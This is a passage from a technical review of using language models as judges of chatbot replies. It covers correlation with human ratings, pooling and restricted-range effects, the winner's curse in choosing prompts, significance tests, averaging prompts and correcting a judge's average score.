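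Staying in role is also only a small part of conversational quality. A voice model that stayed in the doctor's role but ignored everything the patient said would still get a perfect score on this measure.

### Smaller and newer open-weight judges

Small open-weight judges can be very consistent and still agree poorly with people. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both run locally. The models scored 300 answers three times each on a scale of 0 to 100, and nine people rated the same answers. A small version of GPT-2 generated the answers to single questions about facts, mathematics, reasoning, writing and following instructions, so this is indirect evidence about dialogue.

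| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson correlation with people | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average score compared with people's | 23.0 points higher | 9.5 points higher |
| Correlation on factual questions | 0.592 | 0.678 |
| Correlation on writing | 0.156 | 0.132 |

Llama 3 gave more consistent scores when it repeated a judgment, but its scores were further from people's on both overall measures. Disagreement between the human raters can't explain the low correlations, because the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967, which is unusually high for ratings of this kind. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.531 with each other, higher than either had with people's scores, so agreement between two local judges would have been a misleading sign that they agreed with people.

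The judges did best on factual questions and poorly on writing tasks, which are probably closer to conversation. With 60 answers per category, the difference for Qwen2.5 is large enough to take seriously, but 0.156 and 0.132 are too close to tell apart.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TELEVAL*, tested a newer open-weight judge, Qwen3-30B-Instruct, but compared it only with another judge, GPT-4o. Both judges rated the text of replies from five voice chatbots that people had spoken to in Chinese. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation above 0.77 with the average ratings of three people, and Qwen3's had a correlation above 0.75 with GPT-4o's. These results don't show that Qwen3 agrees with people almost as well as GPT-4o does.

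That doesn't follow. If two judges' scores have a correlation of b, and one of them has a correlation of a with people, the other's Pearson correlation with people can be as low as

a × b − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

With a = 0.77 and b = 0.75, the lowest possible value is 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16, and the highest is almost 1. Qwen3 could therefore be an excellent or a poor judge of these replies. The human ratings needed to find out already exist.

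More direct evidence for mid-sized open-weight judges comes from simpler questions. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* compared 37 closed and open-weight models on tasks such as deciding whether an answer was harmful or factually correct. GPT-4o, several open-weight models with at least 32 billion parameters and a few smaller ones, including Qwen2.5 14B, agreed closely with the human labels when given a suitable prompt. However, one person wrote all the labels, and the results may not carry over to very different questions, such as whether an answer is engaging.

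### Cost, privacy and withdrawn models

The best judge may not be the most practical, because companies usually charge for closed models by the amount of text, and a judge that reasons first can write far more than its score needs. Mendonça and colleagues allowed reasoning judges up to 32,768 tokens per answer and other judges up to 8,192. GPT-5 and Qwen3-Next did not give better overall ratings with the extra reasoning, so it makes sense to try a cheaper setting first.

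Open-weight models have no usage fee when developers run them on their own computers, but the hardware can be expensive. Kimi-K2-Thinking is far too large for an ordinary office machine. Qwen3-Next has 80 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, so it runs much faster than its size suggests, and it came within 0.054 of o3. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B run on modest hardware, but with correlations like those Tiwari measured, their scores would be of little use.

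Privacy can rule out a closed judge, however accurate it is, because the developer has to send users' conversations to the company that runs it. Someone who tells a health chatbot about an illness may not have agreed to that, and deleting names doesn't help if other details still identify the person. A developer can run an open-weight judge on the system that already stores the conversations.

Closed services may also block the conversations that most need checking. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* had to drop o1, o1-mini and o3-mini because content filters blocked inputs that seemed illegal or harmful. An open-weight model can still refuse to answer, but no outside filter blocks the request.

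Closed models also make results hard to repeat. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that the models' owners can retrain or retire them at any time, which can make later comparisons invalid or impossible. The 2023 comparison by Zhang and colleagues can no longer be fully repeated, because the ChatGPT model it used, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is no longer available. Anyone with Tulu 13B's weights can still prompt it for written scores and see how much of ChatGPT's 11-point lead came from the scoring method.

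A retrained model that keeps its old name can cause more trouble than a withdrawn one, because the developer's program keeps running and the change may go unnoticed. Suppose a chatbot's average score rises from 3.9 to 4.1 in the month when the judge's owner updates the model. The chatbot may have improved, or the new judge may give higher scores to the same replies. A developer can reduce this problem by requesting a dated version, if the owner offers one, and by having the old and new versions score the same human-rated replies before the old one is withdrawn. With an open-weight judge, the developer can keep the weights, but should also keep the software and settings, since changes to these can affect the scores too.

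## Why can a judge rank chatbots correctly and still misjudge single replies?

A judge can rank chatbots well even if it often misjudges single replies, because averaging many scores cancels much of the error in each one. Svikhnushina and Pu (2023), in *Approximating Online Human Evaluation of Social Chatbots with Prompting*, had an OpenAI model from early 2023 rate 2,200 conversations between people and 11 chatbots. Its scores had a Pearson correlation with people's ratings of only 0.274 for single conversations, but 0.980 for the chatbots' average scores.

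Even a judge that can't tell any chatbot's good conversations from its bad ones could produce both figures. Suppose 27.4% of the variance in both the judge's scores and people's scores comes from differences between chatbots, on which the judge and people agree perfectly, and the rest is unrelated. The correlation for single conversations is then 0.274. Each chatbot has about 200 conversations, so averaging shrinks the unrelated part of the variance from 0.726 to 0.726 / 200 = 0.0036, and the correlation between averages is 0.274 / (0.274 + 0.0036) = 0.99. The real judge may have done better than this on single conversations, but we can't tell from these two figures.

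### How pooling raises a correlation

When researchers pool replies from several chatbots, differences between the chatbots can also raise a correlation calculated reply by reply. In this invented example, a weak chatbot and a good one each write four replies.

| Chatbot | People's scores | Judge's scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 0 |
| Good | 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4, 5, 4, 5 | 0 |
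| Both together | All eight | All eight | 0.90 |

The judge is no help in finding either chatbot's better replies, but the pooled correlation is excellent. A judge that gave 1.5 to every reply from the weak chatbot and 4.5 to every reply from the good one, regardless of content, would reach an even higher correlation of 0.95. Pooling helps explain why the Charles team's judge reached a correlation of 0.488 on the whole DSTC11 test set but only 0.122 on ChatGPT's turns.

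*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) lists grouping the scores by item or by system as the usual alternatives to pooling. Grouping by item compares different chatbots' replies to the same conversation, which suits a judge that must pick the best of several candidates. Grouping by system compares replies from the same chatbot, which suits a developer who wants to find that chatbot's worst replies.

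Pooling can also make a judge look worse than it is. If the judge matched people's scores exactly for the weak chatbot but scored every reply from the good one 3 points too low, the correlation would be perfect within each chatbot's replies but only 0.32 across all eight. The judge would also rate the two chatbots as tied. A pooled figure can also hide a difference between sources. In the role-play study, the overall correlation was 0.519, but the correlation for the model-written replies was about zero.

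### Eight points behind a correlation of 0.95

Svikhnushina and Pu's main result is a system-level correlation of 0.95 on a different set of chatbots. In an earlier study, people played a character in one of 480 emotional situations, chatted with four chatbots built to be empathetic, and rated each conversation as bad, okay or good. Svikhnushina and Pu had the language model play the user in the same situations and then rate the new conversations. The judge therefore never scored the conversations that people had rated, and the correlation compares only the chatbots' average scores.

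Each of the four chatbots counted as two systems, one for positive situations and one for negative ones, so the correlation is computed from only eight points. The table shows the correlation for four versions of the judge prompt.

| | No instructions | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.748 | 0.651 |
| Three rated examples | 0.892 | 0.954 |

The instructions explained how specific qualities, such as empathy and politeness, affect the overall rating. Adding examples raised the correlation with or without these instructions, but adding the instructions raised it only when the prompt also included examples, and lowered it otherwise. This mildly supports using examples, though eight data points are too few for a firm conclusion. The 95% interval is about 0.76 to 0.99 for the best result and 0.09 to 0.95 for the correlation of 0.748. All four prompts were tested on the same conversations,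 so the comparison between them is somewhat more reliable than these intervals suggest.

Svikhnushina and Pu also had two advantages in writing the instructions that a new chatbot's developer might not have. They based the instructions on an analysis of the human ratings they were trying to predict, and they wrote slightly different versions for positive and negative situations. The difference in wording may therefore have moved four of the eight points relative to the other four.

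Svikhnushina and Pu chose Pearson's correlation because it reflects the gap between the best and worst chatbots. But *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) warns that a system with extreme scores can inflate this correlation. Suppose people give four chatbots average scores of 4.2, 4.1, 4.0 and 1.0, and a judge gives them 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 and 1.0. The judge reverses the top three, yet Pearson's correlation is 0.99. Kendall's tau is 0, because the judge puts three of the six pairs of chatbots in the wrong order.

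### Moderate agreement, mostly correct rankings

In *Dialogue-SWEBench*, King and Flanigan (2026) used the same human ratings to check their judge on single conversations and on rankings. Their benchmark tests how well coding agents, programs that find and fix faults in software, solve problems by talking with a simulated user. People rated 30 conversations from each of 12 agents for naturalness and coherence on a three-point scale. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, rated the same 360 conversations.

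| Quality | Kappa, single conversations | Significant differences ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.70 | 42 of 42 (100%) |
| Coherence | 0.51 | 43 of 51 (84.3%) |

This weighted kappa counts a disagreement between 1 and 3 as four times as serious as one between 1 and 2. King and Flanigan attribute the moderate figure for coherence partly to how hard it is to follow the logic of a whole conversation.

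Ranking the agents was an easier test because it included only pairs whose human ratings differed significantly. Of the 66 possible pairs among the 12 agents, the test left out 24 for naturalness and 15 for coherence, probably the ones the judge was most likely to get wrong. Some of the remaining differences were also large. For example, agents using GPT-5 often repeated parts of their hidden instructions to the user, which a judge can mark down without making fine distinctions. The kappas pool all 12 agents, so agreement on conversations from any single agent could be lower.

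### When the ranking is wrong too

Averaging a judge's scores over many replies removes errors that affect all chatbots equally, but not a preference for one of them. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) tested 48 judges on answers from 63 models to 500 prompts and compared the resulting rankings with one based on people's votes. The best judge reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83, ordering about 91% of chatbot pairs the same way as the vote-based ranking. Judges that did better on single answers were not always better at ranking. A judge that is right about nearly everything but overrates one chatbot will still rank that chatbot wrongly.

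Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found that judges do not reliably produce good rankings. They had five judges decide the same 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The comparisons involved nine chatbots, which make 36 pairs.

| Judge | Kappa with the human vote | Kendall's tau, ranking | Pairs in the wrong order |
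|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

Kappa was low for every judge, partly because each comparison has only one person's vote. Yet two judges ranked the chatbots almost as the voters did, and their verdicts were less noisy than human votes. For 22 of the 23 chatbot pairs with a clear difference, 25 of their verdicts were enough to find the voters' favourite reliably, whereas eight of those pairs needed at least 50 human votes.

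Collecting more verdicts didn't make the other judges reliable. Even with the largest samples tested, of up to 100 verdicts, Opus 5.5 failed to reach the voters' conclusion reliably on 8 of the 23 pairs. It also favoured models from its own developer, placing Claude Opus 4 fourth where the voters placed it seventh. Han and Kim point out that these results measure agreement with voters, not correctness, and that the judges' reasoning settings differed. GPT-6 Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result.

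Rankings are also less reliable when the chatbots are similar. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the best judges' rankings of 18 models had a Spearman correlation above 0.9 with people's. But when they counted only pairs with similar human ratings, Kendall's tau for one GPT-4o judge fell by about 25 points. They had already excluded pairs that people's votes couldn't separate, so noise in the votes is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop. Xu, Gaur and colleagues, in *The Progress Illusion*, also found low correlations for every judge when the models performed similarly. Developers often need to compare similar chatbots, because they're usually testing a chatbot against a slightly changed version of itself.

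How much a mistake harms a ranking depends on which pair the judge gets wrong. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) simulated judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of comparisons. The rankings were best when the mistakes were spread evenly over all pairs, and became much worse as more of them fell on pairs of very unequal quality. The paper's tests with real models used school texts and essays, so they are only indirect evidence about dialogue. When the order of two texts was swapped, Gemma 3 4B chose the same text only 22% of the time, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. But their rankings correlated about equally well with teachers' (0.68 and 0.69), because Gemma was much more consistent on pairs that were far apart in quality.

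### Why better chatbots make a judge harder to test

A correlation depends on how much the replies vary in quality. If a dataset contains nonsense, ordinary replies and excellent ones, even a crude judge can put many of them in the right order. If every reply is decent, the same judge has only small differences to detect, but its errors are as large as before.

Statisticians call this restricted range. Suppose a judge's correlation with people is r on a wide range of replies, and u is the spread (standard deviation) of people's scores on a narrower set divided by their spread on the wider one. The correlation on the narrower set is

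r′ = r × u / √(1 + r²(u² − 1)).

When the judge's scores correlate with people's scores at r = 0.6, people's scores account for 0.36 of the variance in the judge's scores and error accounts for 0.64. If the standard deviation of people's scores shrinks to 0.4 of its original size, the variance they account for falls to 0.36 × 0.4² = 0.058, while the error variance stays at 0.64. The correlation falls by about half, to √(0.058 / (0.058 + 0.64)) = 0.29, although the judge is no worse.

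The formula assumes that the judge's scores and people's scores have a straight-line relation, that the judge's errors are equally large for good and bad replies, and that the narrower set was selected by people's scores alone. Real ratings only roughly meet these conditions. For instance, scores near the top of a scale can't vary much upwards.

*Soda-Eval* (2024) argues that the replies in older datasets don't reflect what current chatbots can do. LLM-Eval, a method that scores several qualities with one prompt, reportedly correlated at 0.71 with people's overall ratings of FED conversations. *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* applied the method to its 100 newer conversations, with GPT-4 as the judge, and found a correlation of 0.38. By the formula, restricted range alone would explain the drop if people's scores were about 40% as spread out in the newer set.

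But range probably isn't the whole explanation, because the judge also missed real faults. With the researchers' own prompt, GPT-4 found only 2 of the 12 incoherent conversations. In one conversation, a speaker plans to move back to their home country, then says they aren't moving to different countries. People gave the conversation a 2 overall, while GPT-4 gave it a 5.

Judges' scores can bunch together too. In Yagubyan's test, the scores for the two sets of answers had standard deviations of only 0.9 and 0.6 on the ten-point scale. Repeated scores for the same answer varied by about 0.6, so much of that spread may have been noise.

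### When all the scores are equal

The correlation is undefined when either the people or the judge give every reply the same score. In *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, the experts found no faults in fluency, so the paper reports accuracy instead, which ranged from 97% to 100%. Because there were no faulty conversations to find, this high accuracy is almost no evidence that a judge would notice broken English.

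Undefined correlations can also affect an average unnoticed. Suppose a researcher calculates a separate correlation for each of 60 conversations, but in 15 of them people gave every reply the same score, which makes the correlation undefined. If the other 45 correlations average 0.60, the overall average is 0.60 when the undefined ones are left out, but 0.45 when a program records them as zeros.

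### The ceiling set by noisy human ratings

People rate the same reply differently, so even a perfect judge couldn't match their ratings exactly. The reliability of a set of ratings is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between replies. If a judge scored every reply at its true quality, the correlation between its scores and the ratings would be the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of 0.64, the highest correlation a judge can be expected to reach is 0.8.

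Averaging ratings from more people raises the ceiling. If one person's ratings have reliability q and the raters' errors are independent, the average of k people's ratings has reliability kq / (1 + (k − 1)q).

| Raters per reply | Reliability of the average | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

For the short stories that Chhun and colleagues used, the reported reliabilities of 0.28 for surprise and 0.56 for complexity imply ceilings of 0.53 and 0.75. A correlation of 0.45 would therefore be close to the best possible for surprise but well short of it for complexity. Unlike these ceilings, the human figures that Bavaresco and colleagues report measure how well one typical rater matches the group, and a good judge could exceed them.

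*Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges' ratings correlated more closely with people's for qualities on which people agreed more with each other, such as completeness and helpfulness. The paper concludes that the same qualities are hard for people and models alike. But disagreement among people limits how closely any judge can correlate with them, which would produce the same pattern even if the judge were equally good at every quality.

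As chatbots improve, their replies may differ less in quality, which also lowers the ceiling on how well a judge's scores can correlate with the raters' scores. Suppose three raters per reply give a reliability of 0.64. If the standard deviation of true quality then shrinks to 0.4 of its original size and the raters stay as noisy as before, the reliability falls to 0.22 and the ceiling falls from 0.80 to 0.47.

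### How these effects can look like effects of the prompt

The same judge with the same prompt can produce very different correlations on different data. The first row of this table uses invented numbers, and the other rows are calculated from them with the formulas above.

| Test data | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Varied replies, three raters each | 0.60 |
| The same replies, one rater each | 0.46 |
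| Replies of similar quality, with 0.4 times the spread | 0.29 |
| Mostly very good and very bad replies, with 1.5 times the spread | 0.75 |

Two prompts could be equally good even if one team reported 0.29 for a short one and another reported 0.75 for a detailed one, though readers would probably credit the extra detail. The way researchers choose which replies people will rate can also produce the result in the last row. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had people rate 300 samples chosen to cover low, middle and high judge scores, and warns that this wide range raises its agreement figures.

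Such a comparison can be misleading, as LLM-Eval shows. Its published correlation of 0.71 on FED is nearly twice the 0.378 that the plain prompt in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* achieved on the newer conversations. But when both prompts were run with GPT-4 on the same 100 conversations, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.381 for LLM-Eval and 0.378 for the plain prompt.

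How researchers combine scores can have a similar effect. Gao and colleagues used the same scores from Llama 3.1 70B to rank models in two ways. Ranking by average score gave a correlation of 0.56 with people's ranking, while ranking by which model scored higher on each prompt gave 0.88. Most of the judge's scores were very similar, and the second method made better use of the small differences. A team that changed both its prompt and how it combined scores could easily credit the new wording with the whole gain.

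Running both prompts on the same replies removes most of these problems, but not the effect of pooling. A new prompt might make the judge reward a polished style that only the better chatbot has. In the two-chatbot example, that could raise the pooled correlation from 0.90 to 0.95 even if the judge still couldn't tell either chatbot's good replies from its bad ones.

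## How should a judge prompt be chosen, combined and reported?

A developer can try several judge prompts on replies that people have rated and keep the one whose scores correlate best with those ratings. The correlation will usually be lower on new replies, so the developer needs a second set of rated replies to measure the chosen prompt properly. Averaging the scores from several prompts avoids having to pick one and tends to help a little, but it can't remove mistakes that the judge makes with all of them.

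### Why the winning prompt looks better than it is

A measured correlation has a standard error of about (1 − r²) / √(n − 1), where r is the true correlation and n is the number of replies. With 100 replies and a true correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.75 / 9.95 = 0.075, so measured values between 0.35 and 0.65 would be unsurprising. A prompt that scores 0.55 may therefore be no better than one that scores 0.50.

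The more prompts a developer tries, the more likely one is to do well by chance. Suppose every prompt's scores have a true correlation of 0.5 with people's scores. The table shows the highest correlation a developer should expect to see among the prompts when testing them on 100 replies, depending on how closely the prompts' scores correlate with one another.

| Prompts tried | Correlation of 0.8 between prompts | Correlation of 0.95 between prompts |
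|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

A search for the best judge prompt can realistically cover 80 candidates. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025) searches 80 prompting strategies, or 4,480 judge configurations once the model, temperature and other settings vary too. The winner's score in such a search tends to overstate how well it will judge new replies. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this overstatement, which statisticians call the winner's curse, arises whenever researchers choose between alternatives and evaluate the winner on the same labelled data.

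*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested programs that rewrite prompts automatically. It compared the accuracy gain on the examples used to choose a prompt with the gain on other examples. The tasks were classification and school mathematics, so this is indirect evidence about judges. One program, GEPA, chose between prompts for classifying bank customers' requests, using the prompts' scores on only 16 requests. Accuracy rose by 18.8 percentage points on those 16 requests, but by only 1.2 points on 600 others. When the choice was based on 256 requests, the two gains differed by at most 3 points.

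Starting from a good prompt didn't help. In another experiment with 16 items, a model refined an instruction that already worked well. The apparent gains on two tasks were 12.5 and 14.1 points, but the real changes were −2.2 and 0.0.

Testing the first and last prompts on 64 unused items removed the average overstatement of the gain and reduced the typical error in the estimate from 15.5 to 5.7 points. A check of that size can show that a large apparent gain isn't real, but it can't confirm a small gain.

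### Choosing on one set and reporting on another

The remedy is to split the rated replies into two sets before trying any prompts. The developer uses the first set to write prompts, pick few-shot examples and choose the best prompt, then runs that prompt once on the second set and reports the result. All replies from one conversation belong in the same set, because otherwise the prompt would be tested on conversations that were used to develop it.

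The second set should come from the chatbots that the judge will rate. In the role-play study by Lu and colleagues, a small Llama 3.1 judge's naturalness scores correlated with people's at 0.302 for model-written replies and −0.178 for human-written ones. Testing on the wrong source could have led a developer to wrongly reject or trust the judge.

A prompt that correlates well with human ratings on the conversations used to choose it can do much worse on new ones, as happened in the DSTC12 challenge. Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*, tried various prompts, three models and several ways of shortening the conversation. For each of ten qualities, they kept the combination that correlated best with human ratings. The average correlation was 0.22 on the conversations they used for choosing but only 0.06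 on the hidden test set, or 0.15 ignoring minus signs, as the challenge did. The correlation for trust fell from 0.38 to 0.01 and for skill from 0.33 to −0.22, while the one for overall quality fell less, from 0.40 to 0.31.

Selection was only part of the cause. The test conversations were also longer than the earlier ones, and their human ratings used different scales. But the sets used for selection were very small, with at most about 90 conversations per quality and 30 for overall quality.

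When there are too few ratings for two large sets, a researcher can split them repeatedly. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, fix a shortlist of prompts and then randomly divide a fresh pool of items many times. Each time, they use one part to decide how much weight each prompt gets and the other to measure the result. The average over the splits estimates how well this way of choosing works, rather than how well a single prompt that won by chance did. On exam-style questions, this sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt beat the default.

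Testing a judge prompt on separate samples doesn't help much if there are very few of them. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), a program added examples from 20 rated samples to a judge prompt, and the judge's agreement with people on ten other samples rose from 0.80 to 0.86. With only ten samples, that rise could easily be chance.

### Comparing two prompts on the same replies

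Two prompts should always rate the same replies. If the sample happens to contain many difficult replies, both correlations fall, and much of this shared luck cancels when we compare them. Williams's test takes this into account. It calculates

t = (r₁ − r₂) × √[(n − 1)(1 + ρ) / (2D(n − 1)/(n − 3) + m²(1 − ρ)³)],

where r₁ and r₂ are the two prompts' correlations with people, ρ is their correlation with each other, m is the mean of r₁ and r₂, and D = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − ρ² + 2r₁r₂ρ. With 100 replies, a t above 1.98 or below −1.98 is significant at the usual 5% level. The table applies the test to correlations of 0.55 and 0.50.

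| Replies rated | Standard error of the gap | t, with 100 replies | Replies needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different replies for each prompt | 0.103 | 0.49 | About 1,600 per prompt |
| Same replies, ρ = 0.8 | 0.053 | 0.94 | About 440 |
| Same replies, ρ = 0.95 | 0.027 | 1.87 | About 110 |

The first row uses an ordinary test for separate samples. Testing both prompts on the same replies requires far fewer human ratings, especially when the prompts are worded similarly. But a gap of 0.05 on 100 replies is still not significant in any of these cases.

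Williams's test is for Pearson's correlation and assumes roughly normal scores. For other coefficients, or when several replies come from one conversation, a researcher can use bootstrapping, which means drawing whole conversations at random with replacement, recalculating the gap, and repeating this thousands of times to see how much it varies. Bootstrapping needs a reasonably large sample, and Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Neither method corrects the winner's curse if the developer tests only the best of twenty prompts.

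### Letting a program search for the prompt

Automatic prompt optimisation can greatly improve a judge. *HPSS* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2025) varied eight features of a judge prompt, including the scale, the number of rated examples and the order of its parts. The search tried 71 of the 12,960 possible combinations for each quality being judged. It favoured options that had done well so far and kept the combination with the highest correlation on half of the data. The table shows Spearman correlations on the other half of Topical-Chat, averaged over four qualities.

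| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 0.562 | 0.511 |
| Analysis before the score, 20 answers averaged | 0.635 | 0.604 |
| The same, with rated examples | 0.660 | 0.636 |
| OPRO, where a language model proposes new combinations | 0.695 | 0.629 |
| HPSS | 0.740 | 0.697 |

These gains are much larger than those from rewording alone, and they can't come from the winner's curse because the test half wasn't used in the search. However, both halves come from the same old dataset, so the result doesn't show how well the prompts would work on replies from new chatbots.

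Some evidence suggests that the prompts transfer between datasets. When Wen and colleagues used the engagingness prompt found for Qwen on short stories to rate Topical-Chat, the correlation was 0.737, compared with 0.635 for the starting prompt and 0.760 for a prompt tuned on Topical-Chat itself. Features of the prompt didn't transfer as well between judges. Ten was the best number of rated examples for GPT-4o-mini on average and the worst for Qwen, so it makes sense to run the search with the judge that will do the rating. One search with GPT-4o-mini cost about $8 per quality.

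A tuned prompt can also fail when the replies change. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) had judges rate 500 chatbot turns from online shopping conversations and re-optimised the prompt six times as human ratings came in. It abruptly changed the mix of human scores after turn 214. The table shows how much each method reduced the judge's average error compared with keeping the first prompt.

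| Method and judge | Before the change | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the rubric, GPT-5.4-nano | 58.0% | −12.1% | 24.9% |
| Rewriting the rubric, Gemma 4 | 59.2% | −11.0% | 38.6% |
| Choosing examples, GPT-5.4-nano | 10.5% | 5.1% | 10.9% |
| Choosing examples, Gemma 4 | 39.7% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

The rewritten rubrics did best at first but later did worse than the original prompt. They may have captured which scores were typical as well as what makes a reply good. If so, correlation would have worsened less than average error did, because correlation isn't affected by the general level of the scores. Each figure is the median of only three runs. The experiment also assumed that a human rates every turn immediately, which would make a judge unnecessary.

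An optimiser can also change the question the judge answers. *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) lets the user freeze parts of a prompt so that the search can't edit them. In a judge prompt, the definition of the quality, the scale and the answer format are good candidates for freezing. Freezing protects only the text, since a change elsewhere in the prompt can still affect how the model applies a frozen definition.

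### Using several wordings instead of one

Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) found in *State of What Art?* that rewording instructions could change language models' scores and ranking, and proposed evaluating each model with many prompts (multi-prompt evaluation). For a judge, this means reporting the average, lowest and highest correlation with human ratings across several wordings. The average is the best guide for someone who will write their own version of the prompt. Anyone who plans to use the best-scoring wording also needs its correlation on replies that weren't used to choose it.

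A developer can also average the scores themselves. Suppose k prompts each have a correlation of r with people and ρ with one another, and we rescale all the scores to a variance of 1. The sum of the k scores has a covariance of kr with people's scores. Its variance is k, from the prompts themselves, plus k(k − 1)ρ, from the pairs. The correlation between the sum and people's scores is therefore

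kr / √(k + k(k − 1)ρ) = r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)).

Dividing the sum by k to get the average doesn't change this. With r = 0.5 and five prompts, the correlation rises to 0.546 if ρ is 0.8, but only to 0.510 if ρ is 0.95.

Adding more prompts soon stops helping, because the correlation can't exceed r / √ρ, which is 0.559 for ρ = 0.8 and 0.513 for ρ = 0.95. Averaging shrinks the errors that differ between prompts, but not the ones they share. A judge that prefers replies that sound like an AI assistant will probably do so however the developer phrases the question.

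In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two judges rated mathematics solutions with three different prompts, using 64 answers per prompt to remove random noise. The rankings from different prompts had correlations above 0.9. If the correlation between prompts is 0.9, averaging three prompts would raise a correlation of 0.5 to only 0.518. Averaging across prompts helps more when each prompt gives a single answer, because single answers are noisier, but repeating one prompt would provide some of the same benefit.

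The formula also applies to repeats, with ρ as the correlation between two runs of the same prompt. Averaging them can be worthwhile if the temperature is high enough for the runs to differ. On Topical-Chat, Wen and colleagues compared the single most likely answer with the average of 20 answers, using the prompt that asks for analysis and includes examples. Averaging raised the correlation from 0.600 to 0.660 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.583 to 0.636 for Qwen. Repeats can also be easy to collect. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) requests eight answers in a single call.

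Different models should make more varied mistakes than one model with different prompts. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) averaged the scores that up to five models gave to answers in eight Indian languages. Each column below shows the correlation with the average of two people's ratings, calculated as the cosine of the angle reported in the paper.

| Quality | One model | Five models | Projected limit | A third person |
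|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The models' correlations with one another were only 0.35 to 0.53, so averaging helped a lot. From those figures, the formula predicts 0.62, 0.36 and 0.42 for five models, close to the actual results. Mukherjee and colleagues emphasise that on the two more subjective qualities, even an unlimited number of these models would not match a third person, because the models share errors. That conclusion extrapolates from five models, and the remaining gap for hallucinations is tiny.

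Combining models doesn't always help. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), which tested judges on debate speeches, found that combining three weak models gave a 5-point improvement but combining strong ones gave none.

### Correcting the judge's average score

If a judge is generally too generous or too harsh, a small human-rated sample can correct its average:

corrected average = judge's average on all replies − (judge's average − people's average on the rated sample).

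Prediction-powered inference corrects a judge's average score using a smaller set of replies that people have also scored. Suppose a judge's scores for 1,000 replies average 4.1. On 100 other replies from the same chatbot, the judge's scores average 4.2 and human scores average 3.7. The judge's average is 0.5 too high, so the corrected average for the 1,000 replies is 3.6. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this method is unbiased for yes-or-no verdicts whatever the sample sizes.

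The corrected average may still be imprecise. For n judged replies and m separate human-rated ones, its variance is the variance of the judge's scores divided by n, plus the variance of the judge's errors divided by m. If the judge's scores and people's scores both have a variance of 1 and their correlation is r, the errors have a variance of 2(1 − r). At r = 0.5, the errors vary as much as the human ratings do, so using the judge makes the average no more precise than the human ratings alone would. Newer versions of the method therefore give the judge's scores less weight when they correlate weakly with people's.

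| Correlation with people | Standard error, 100 human ratings alone | With the simple correction | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.088 |
| 0.8 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.065 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 judge scores are worth only about 29 extra human ratings. At 0.8, they are worth about 139. Arawjo suggests using a judge this way only if its squared correlation is at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63), and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The best judge of conversations in *MEDAL* had a correlation of 0.475, or about 0.23 when squared, just above that lower limit. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compared judges' scores with workers' ratings, also found that adding judges' scores made estimates only slightly more precise than using human ratings alone.

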